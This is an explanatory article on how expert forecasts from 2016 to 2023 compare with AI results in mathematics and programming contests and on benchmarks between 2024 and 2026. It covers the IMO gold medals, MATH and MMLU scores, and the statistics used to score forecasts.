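# Expert-level AI milestones of 2024 to 2026 compared with earlier forecasts

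## How a milestone is compared with a forecast

Researchers, tournament organisers and forecasting websites have collected predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2016, and enough expert-level results arrived between 2024 and 2026 to check many of them. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had asked 169 people when an AI would do this. The superforecasters among them, generalists who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave the result a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

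A milestone is a stated achievement by an AI system, with a date that anyone can check. The gold medal is one of a series of these. Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024, when its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six olympiad problems for a silver-medal score (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). That autumn, OpenAI's model o1 outscored people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 as the first model to do so.

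At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. A few weeks later, Google's Gemini solved 10 of 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). OpenAI's entry solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11 (Willison, 2025).

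*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect olympiad score by an AI in 2026. By then the harder targets were open research problems. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

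| Milestone | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Silver-medal score at the IMO | Google DeepMind | July 2024 |
| Score above PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 (announcement) |
| Gold-medal score at the IMO | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | July 2025 |
| Gold-level score at the informatics olympiad | OpenAI | August 2025 (announcement) |
| Gold-level score at the ICPC World Finals | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 4 September 2025 |
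| Perfect score at the IMO | RedNote | July 2026 |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | 5 September 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | 20 November 2026 (announcement) |

A list like this leaves out all milestones that have not happened yet, because those milestones have no date to compare with the forecast. Statisticians call this "censoring".

### What forecasters state, and who they are

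Some forecasts predict when a task will become feasible. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), first sent to published AI researchers in 2016, asked how many years would pass before a given task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The median answer was 10 years for a 50% chance that an AI could write a top-forty hit.

Other forecasts give the probability that something will happen by a deadline. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters can also predict a score on a given date. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that paid forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems. In a survey later scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast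 for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

People give different answers depending on which of these forms a question takes. When the 2016 survey asked for the probability of a top-forty hit within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%, although the answers to the date question implied 50%. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked ten of the survey's tasks for this effect. The probability question produced later forecasts than the date question on five tasks, earlier forecasts on two, and no difference on three. A milestone can therefore seem to have surprised the same researchers badly or only mildly, depending on which of their answers it is compared with.

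Forecasters also differ in what they stand to lose. Hypermind pays its forecasters under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities the most. Metaculus, a website, pools many people's probability forecasts into one community forecast. Researchers who fill in a survey lose nothing by being wrong, while bettors lose money. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes one such bet, made in May 2023. But a bet needs two people who disagree, so its terms are better evidence of how far apart their opinions were than of what most people thought.

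### Median, percentile, calibration and Brier score

A hypothetical forecaster in 2022 might give an AI a 10% chance of winning a gold medal at the olympiad by 2026, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2045. The median of this forecast is 2032, meaning the forecaster thinks the medal is equally likely to come before or after that year. The 10th percentile is 2026 and the 90th is 2045. Forecasts of scores also have percentiles. Faster progress than expected puts the outcome at a *low* percentile of a date forecast, because the milestone comes early, but at a *high* percentile of a score forecast.

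A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Out of 100 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, about ten occur. No single result can establish or refute calibration, because it is a property of a long record. Calibration also does not by itself make forecasts very informative. Someone who knows that 30% of a certain kind of event happen, and gives each one a 30% chance, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

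The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²*

Lower scores are better. On the olympiad gold, a forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, which is close to the worst possible score. The domain experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won, the 2.3% forecast would have scored 0.0005. Over a longer record, according to Levermore, always answering 50% scores 0.25 and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

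One very bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is poor. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 43 events and exactly one happens, the average Brier score is about 0.02, which is excellent, and the calibration is almost exact. The superforecasters' 2.3% looks bad because their forecasts on other AI questions in the same tournament missed in the same direction, and that pattern is stronger evidence than the medal alone. The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error. A forecaster who expects everything too late can get the same score as one who expects everything too soon, so the score by itself cannot show that progress was faster than people expected.

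### What "early" can mean

If the medal had come in 2029, a newspaper could fairly have reported that it arrived three years early for the forecaster whose median was 2032. That alone would not be evidence of a mistake, because half of all milestones should arrive before a calibrated forecaster's median dates. Evidence of a mistake would require a record over many questions in which the share arriving before the median was far from half.

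The actual medal came in 2025, before this forecaster's stated range of 2026 to 2045. This is a stronger sense of "early" than arriving before the median, because only one outcome in ten should fall before a calibrated forecaster's 10th percentile. How strong depends on the width of the range. If a less certain forecaster had given the same median but put the 10th percentile at 2024, the medal would have fallen within the range.

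With a deadline forecast, "early" usually means that the event happened although the forecaster had given it a low probability. That probability shows how surprising the event was, but not how many years early it came. A forecaster who gave a 2.3% probability by 2025 could have had a median of 2030 with little uncertainty or a median of 2060 with a lot. Saying that AI beat such a forecast "by a decade" requires a date from the same forecaster.

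Score forecasts raise a similar problem, because comparing medians leaves out the spread of the forecasts. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the best result was 72.6%. Whether that gap is large depends on the spread. For the first year of the Hypermind forecasts the spread is known, and *AI forecasting two years in* places the results in the far right tail of the predicted distributions.

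### Which date counts

The date a milestone arrived depends on the forecasting question, because questions define arrival differently. ESPAI asked when a task would become *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that point directly, but a later success shows the latest it could have happened. Two laboratories produced a gold-medal score in July 2025, so the task was feasible in this sense by about July 2024.

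Levermore allowed for the same lag when scoring the 2016 survey in February 2023. Six and a half years had passed, but Levermore counted only the forecasts for the first five and a half, and checked whether an AI system had publicly reached each milestone by the time of writing. This method probably still undercounts the milestones reached, as Levermore warned, because laboratories may have reached some without announcing it.

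Most contests and bets are settled by a public demonstration. Christiano's bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky required a credible public announcement about an AI built before the 2025 contest, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. The conditions of a test can matter more than the date. Google DeepMind's silver-medal systems of 2024 took two to three days of computation, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 system read the ordinary text and finished within the contest's time limit. The informatics olympiad shows the effect of conditions more clearly. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that a model derived from o1 had scored 213 points on that year's problems under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it at the 49th percentile of contestants.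 With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. AI therefore reached gold in informatics in either 2024 or 2025, depending on whether a forecast question required the official limit.

Days can also pass between an achievement and its announcement, which matters only when a forecast's deadline falls between the two. The ICPC finals took place on 4 September 2025, and Google published its result on 17 September. According to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution on a Saturday and the company announced it the following Tuesday.

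*Public release* can come much later. Google DeepMind planned to give its gold-medal model to a group of trusted testers before offering it to subscribers, and the model behind the Navier–Stokes solution was not available to the public when OpenAI announced the result. The Metaculus question on olympiad gold set a stricter condition, that the model be open source, but the bettor of May 2023 dropped it so that a closed model would count as a win. The delay doesn't always affect the comparison. On the day OpenAI reported o1's science scores, it released only an early version, o1-preview, but that version scored 73% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the human experts, who scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

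Even careful forecasters can find their own wording hard to apply. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes its writer's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, the writer first decided that the prediction had plainly failed, then looked more closely and found the matter more ambiguous.

### Why twenty surprises may not be twenty

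Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 20 score forecasts and states a 95th percentile for each. Every outcome then has a 5% chance of landing above that mark, and on average one of the 20 will. If the questions are independent, the chance of seeing exactly *k* such outcomes is

*C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ*

where *C(20, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 20. This gives 36% for none, 38% for one, 19% for two and 6% for three. What remains, for four or more, is about 1.6%. Anyone who found four or more results above the 95th percentile would have good grounds to say that the forecaster underestimated progress.

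The calculation depends heavily on the outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that the 20 questions fall into four groups of five, and that within each group either all the outcomes exceed their mark or none does. The forecaster is still calibrated, and the expected number of surprises is still one. But surprises now come five at a time, so the chance of four or more rises from 1.6% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and seeing that many is no longer strong evidence against the forecaster.

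The outcomes of AI forecasting questions are correlated. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported gains over its earlier model GPT-4o in three fields. Scores rose from 12% to 74% on AIME, an American school mathematics exam, from the 11th to the 89th percentile in programming contests, and from 51% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. A forecaster who did not foresee the training method behind o1 would have missed all three gains. The 2025 medal results were just as closely connected. The main model in OpenAI's informatics entry was the same, unmodified model that had won gold in mathematics. Lin and Cheng write that Gemini's ICPC result built directly on its olympiad result.

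Benchmark scores show the same dependence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank AI models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some of this correlation arises because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlations also describe scores, not forecasting errors, and a forecaster could have foreseen a general rise in scores and allowed for it. Shared errors are what upset the calculation, and the medals that came from a single model are more direct evidence of those.

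The reason scores move together is unsettled. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single "general capability" component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Models may have an underlying ability that helps with everything, or scores may rise together because developers pay to improve many separate skills at once. The analysis also identifies a weaker second component, associated with Anthropic's Claude models, which do well at computer-use tasks and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. This borderline significant result hints that a surprise in mathematics need not come with a surprise in office work. Results within mathematics and contest programming are much more closely related, so the three gold-level results of summer 2025 are better counted as one or two surprises than as three.

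## Forecasts of exam scores from 2021 and 2022

In 2021, forecasters began predicting how AI models would score on two exams, MATH and MMLU, in each of the next four years. Other groups answered similar questions in 2022, after the first results had come as a big surprise. Readers can therefore compare forecasts made before and after those results.

### The exams and the first forecasts

MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students. A model has to produce its own answer rather than choose from a list, so lucky guesses are rare. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* gives the size of the set as 12,500 problems, including 5,000 for testing, in five levels of difficulty. According to a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the test's creators gave it to computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model in early 2021 scored about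 7%. The creators also noticed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. If that continued, they wrote, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. At least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school level to professional exams. Random guessing earns about 25%. When the test came out in September 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%. Expert level, defined as the 95th percentile of test takers in each subject, is about 89.8%.

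Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving probability distributions as well as single numbers. For MATH, the crowd's central forecasts were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%.

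These forecasts seemed high at the time. Steinhardt called the 52% "a big update" and was not sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, also expected slower progress on both exams than the crowd did.

### June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
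| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to misleading images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. A calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent questions this way only about 5% of the time, but these questions weren't independent, since MATH and MMLU both test language models. The crowd was close on the other two benchmarks and slightly overestimated the result on one. The error therefore seems to have been about language models, and four questions are too few to support a broader claim.

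Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3% on MATH, on 30 June 2022, the day of the forecast deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and readers might have concluded that forecasters were overexcited about AI. But the crowd's next forecast, 21% for June 2023, would still have been too low. Minerva almost reached the score the crowd had forecast for 2025, three years early.

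No such accident affected MMLU. Less than four months after the crowd made its forecast for June 2022, DeepMind's Gopher passed it with a score of 60.0% in December 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% in March 2022.

### How Minerva got from 7% to 50%

Steinhardt's July 2022 essay *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* described the changes that had made the jump possible. Google started from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google's tool for collecting web text kept the formulas, which earlier tools had often removed. The researchers also used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

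Finally, Minerva attempted each problem many times, and its most common answer counted as final. This majority vote raised its score by almost 17 percentage points. It works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so correct attempts agree more often than mistakes do. The full model scored only 7 points higher than a smaller version with 62 billion parameters.

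A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had set the old record of 6.9%, and few research groups had tried the test. The low score that the forecasters started from therefore partly reflected how little effort had gone into raising it. The MATH paper was right that larger models alone would not be enough, but the other improvements arrived within about a year and a half.

### June 2023

In his July 2022 essay, Steinhardt also forecast scores for June 2023, with medians of 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU. The Metaculus community's median was 74% on MATH and similar to Steinhardt's on MMLU. Hypermind's crowd forecast lower scores, 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU.

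The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI forecasting two years in* places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's personal forecasts, so progress was a little slower than his median on MATH and a little faster on MMLU. Metaculus's forecasts were slightly better. Hypermind did well on MATH, where the result fell inside its fairly narrow range, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its distribution.

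Hypermind's forecasters had less excuse the second time. Their forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, about a month after Steinhardt's, and he had already written publicly that their median forecast for MMLU looked too low. It is unclear how many of them had revisited the question. A reader of the review asked whether the crowd's figure still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated.

The date of a forecast also matters in judging Metaculus. The final median for its question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.61%, and the result was 86.4%. GPT-4's score was public by then, so the final median is hardly a forecast. The forecasts from July 2022 deserve the credit.

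*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in the first year and that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second. The evidence that researchers improved is thin. Hardly any of them had registered numbers in 2021. Steinhardt believed they would have done worse than Hypermind's crowd, but he based this on informal conversations and his own surprise at the crowd's forecasts. The experts who did well in 2022 had volunteered, and they made formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy. Steinhardt thought that self-selection and extra effort explained some of the difference.

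### June 2024 and June 2025

Forecasters had to predict the highest score reached by each date, so the correct answer could not fall from one year to the next. The June 2023 score of 69.6% therefore already showed that Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for the two remaining years were much too low.

| Date | Hypermind forecast, August 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
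| June 2022 | 12.7% | no forecast | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a question written to match Hypermind's, closed in June 2025 but has not yet been officially resolved. The 94.8% figure is Metaculus' resolution of a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked for the best score by the start of 2025. According to OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the company's o3 model had scored 98.1% by mid-2025, though on a subset of 500 MATH problems.

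Hypermind's 2021 forecast for June 2025 was therefore about 43 points too low. The Metaculus forecast of 88%, made a year later, was much closer, but it still implied that the best model would get 12% of the problems wrong, more than twice the actual share of 5% or less.

The 2022 forecast was more accurate on MMLU. The Metaculus medians were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3%, above the 89.8% that marks expert level. If no other eligible model did much better, the June 2025 forecast was almost exactly right three years in advance. The maximum score of 100% limited the possible error, because a forecast of 93% can't be more than 7 points too low.

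MATH scores depend on whether models may use tools. In August 2023, weeks after the second deadline, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that should count. One pointed out that the human comparison scores came from people without calculators, and that many contest problems become much easier with a program that can try a thousand cases. Another replied that a model's tools are part of what it can do. If tool use counts, models first reached 80% on MATH in the summer of 2023, only about a year after Minerva.

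### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gives a second test of forecasts from 2022. It ran from June to October of that year, with AI experts and superforecasters answering the same questions. Roughly half of the participants were superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the next stage, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and everyone debated the questions again and could revise their forecasts. There were four stages in all. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

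In three of the AI questions, participants forecast scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute later published the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes. The last row of the table is the tournament's question about an AI winning olympiad gold.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
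|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures are best read as the probability of a score *at least as high* as the one reached, because forecasters give little probability to any exact score, such as 90.0%. Readers can work out this probability from the percentiles that a forecaster states.

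In the final stage, for example, the AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. This means they saw a 50% chance of a score above 80% and a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Suppose a model scored 90%, which is two-thirds of the way from the first mark to the second. If the probability falls evenly between the marks, the experts had given a score of 90% or more a chance of

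*50% − ⅔ × (50% − 5%) = 20%*

Because the published 21.4% was calculated this way, it should be read differently from a probability on a yes-or-no question, where a forecaster hopes to have given the actual outcome close to 100%. For a score, 100% would mean that the result was lower than anything the forecaster thought possible. Over many score questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average of 50%.

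All six benchmark figures are below 50%, so both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all three tests. The experts' misses were modest, and their highest figure was 43.5%. If the tests were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have three figures that low or lower about 8% of the time. For the superforecasters, whose highest figure was 20.1%, the chance is about 0.8%. Both chances are larger in reality because the tests were not independent. Bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' record, but it is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters'.

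The olympiad question lowers both averages. On the three benchmarks alone, the experts average 30% and the superforecasters 12.2%. The olympiad question could be included in the averages only because an AI had won gold. Otherwise it would still be open, and the published averages would have been these higher figures.

The superforecasters nonetheless did better than the Metaculus community had expected. In August 2023 the community gave a 25% chance that the 2024 result on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. According to the Institute's figures, neither result did, since the superforecasters had given each outcome more than a 5% chance.

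### Why the forecasts were too low

Some forecasters hadn't heard that Minerva had just scored 50.3% on MATH. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, implying that two more years of work would almost certainly add less than 5 points. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and allows that some may have run out of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps just because they knew about the result.

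The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably in the later stages. At least one participant quoted Steinhardt's account of the 2022 results and took it as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The group's final forecasts were still too low, so missing the Minerva announcement can't fully explain their error.

Other news was secret. One person who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. For some of that time, everyone else was predicting a score that already existed. This made the public's forecasts look worse than their understanding of the technology was, and more skill with public information could not have completely fixed the problem.

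The forecasts also missed partly because their ranges were too narrow, particularly in 2021. When few people have tried a test and models score only 7% on it, scores can rise a lot once a large laboratory starts working on it. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had looked at such cases might have kept a median near 13% for MATH and still allowed for a score of 50%. Planned Obsolescence points out that Hypermind's crowd thought even 20% was very unlikely.

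In the XPT, the experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to what happened because their medians were higher, even though their ranges from the median to the 95th percentile were narrower.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions, and several participants complained. Lifland estimated a 40% chance of having included the 2022 MMLU result in a 90% interval if the site had allowed any range. For MATH, Lifland hadn't used the widest range available, and was 90% sure that the result would have been above the 95th percentile of the forecast even without the limit.

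A second group provides better evidence, because it faced no such limits. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had thought it unlikely that AI would do this well even four years later. Its members earned a high hourly rate and were still surprised, which counts against the idea that Hypermind's crowd did badly from lack of effort because its prizes averaged only about $20 per question.

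The participant who knew about GPT-4 suggested another cause. Hypermind's website plotted the current record beside the question, which might have pulled less informed forecasters down towards it. The second MMLU forecast fits this explanation well. Hypermind's median for June 2023 was 72.5%, just 5 points above the record at the time. Minerva, however, was much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57. It scored 75.0% on them, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A single model with the strengths of both would have scored higher than the record by

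*(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points*

which makes 74.2%. The crowd's median for a whole year later was below what two published models could already do between them.

Anchoring on the current score is a less convincing explanation for the MATH forecasts. The forecasters who predicted 12.7% for 2022 also predicted 52% for 2025, more than seven times the record at the time, so they expected a large but gradual rise. Metaculus forecasters also knew the current records, and in 2022 they came close on both exams.

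### What the accurate forecasters did

Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 took one hour of a research group's weekly meeting. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning in enough detail to check it against the result.

The group first extended the trend. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would bring the record to 85%. On other benchmarks, gains had usually slowed after a sudden leap, so the group guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed, which would bring it to 71%.

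The group then made a separate estimate based on possible improvements to Minerva. A better way of choosing among its many attempts looked most promising. The smaller version of the model produced a correctly reasoned solution to at least 68% of problems within 256 attempts, about 25 points more than majority voting got right. More training on mathematics might add around 5 points, better prompting 3 to 5, and a better-trained base model 4. Assuming a large laboratory tried, the group's median forecast was a gain of 21 points, which again gave a score of 71%.

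They also considered the chance that nobody would try. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is

*e⁻¹·⁷ ≈ 18%*

The same calculation for papers specifically about mathematics, at 1.1 a year, gives a 33% chance that none would appear. If the two were independent, the chance of neither appearing would be about 6%. Steinhardt doubled this to 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other and because a laboratory with a new model might not test it on MATH. This left a meaningful probability of scores in the low fifties.

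The resulting median was 71%. Steinhardt then saw that Metaculus was at 74% and raised his median to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%. He also cited past underestimates of progress as a reason to go higher. The group used the same approach for MMLU but relied more on past trends because the test had a longer history of steady gains.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt attributes about 8 points of the year's MATH gain to training a model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 to GPT-4's greater size, 4 to a better balance between size and training data, and 2 to more data. The group had listed most of these factors and estimated their effects roughly correctly. It had forgotten that newer models train on more data, and it hadn't considered that a new record-holding model could be worse than Minerva in some respects. GPT-4 had much less extra training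 on mathematics than Minerva, which Steinhardt guesses lowered its score by a point.

Luck also played a part. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also had a better method of choosing among attempts, as the group had anticipated, which raised the score by about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded that result because the researchers had trained the method on data that the rules did not allow. A score near 80% would have been at about the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. That would still have been a good result for the forecast, but it would have underestimated progress instead of slightly overestimating it. Steinhardt also judged doubtful cases, and admitted in the essay that this was "a bit sketchy".

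Practice with setting ranges seems to have helped forecasters, apart from any knowledge of AI. Steinhardt and the XPT's experts gave almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, 80.7% and 80%, but Steinhardt's 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. That difference mattered, because in August 2023 Metaculus gave a 15% chance of a score above 95% and only a 7% chance of one above 97.5%. Steinhardt credits the wider range mainly to calibration practice, since most new forecasters don't realise how wide a 95% range needs to be.

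## The International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad work alone on six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. They write their proofs in ordinary language, and human experts grade each one from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, whereas the MATH benchmark gives models credit for the right final answer. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The hard ones, problems 3 and 6, can be very difficult even for professional mathematicians, according to Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest.

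Gold medals go to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the score needed depends on how well they do that year. The IMO's *Results* page gives cutoffs of 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A score of 28, equal to four perfect solutions, would have won gold in seven of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024. An AI of constant ability could therefore win gold one year and miss it the next.

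The contest still suits forecasters because it has a fixed date and new problems every July. Models may have seen the answers to older tests during training. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contest problems as soon as they come out, found strong signs that this had happened with the 2024 AIME. By 2021 AI developers also had a public goal, the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to win a gold medal with an AI that was open source before the contest began.

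### The forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would develop, and they had trouble finding a disagreement that events could settle. Yudkowsky named several things that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, but a bet on those might take decades to resolve. The olympiad was one of the few questions that could be settled soon.

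*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano changed his first guesses considerably after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs, and settled on at most an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and said at least 16%. He objected to the Grand Challenge's open-source rule because he thought such a technicality could hide a real capability, so his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

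Christiano's 4% forecast was for the hardest problem, which he defined in advance by a rule. It was problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In those cases, it was problem 3. Christiano expected computers to grind through most geometry and some algebra without much insight, and did not want to count that as a triumph.

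Christiano thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because gold left more room for luck. In some years four solved problems are enough, and an AI would have four chances to get a convenient set of problems. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought Christiano had still underestimated how much more likely gold was. The reader argued that a specialised AI might have scored 35 points at the 2015 olympiad while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

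Another reader thought a gold medal was more likely and put the chance at 30%. On Manifold, where people bet with the site's own currency, the price for a gold by the end of 2025 was 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. The trader complained that the bet would tie up money for years. That gives people little reason to correct a mistaken price, so these early prices are weak evidence of what people believed.

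The XPT's forecasts came a few months later. Its domain experts gave a probability of 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano's, and its superforecasters gave only 2.3%. Yet because of Minerva's result, both groups had better evidence of fast progress than Christiano and Yudkowsky had in 2021.

The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* is older than all of these, having opened in March 2021. In October 2024 the community's median forecast was July 2026, with a 25% chance of a medal by March 2025 and a 75% chance by October 2028. Google DeepMind's silver-medal result was already public by then, so this median deserves less credit than a similar one from 2022 would.

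In early July 2025, the page for a related Metaculus question, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), also showed forecasts for two kinds of gold medal. The median date was January 2026 for a publicly available language model and June 2026 for an open-source AI. No olympiad takes place between July and January, so the first median implied a roughly even chance that a public model would win gold within days.

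### The results from 2024 to 2026

| Olympiad | Gold cutoff | AI result | Problems the AI did not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 28 (Google DeepMind) | 3 and 5 |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 6 |
| 2026 | 29 | 42 (RedNote, Huawei) | none |

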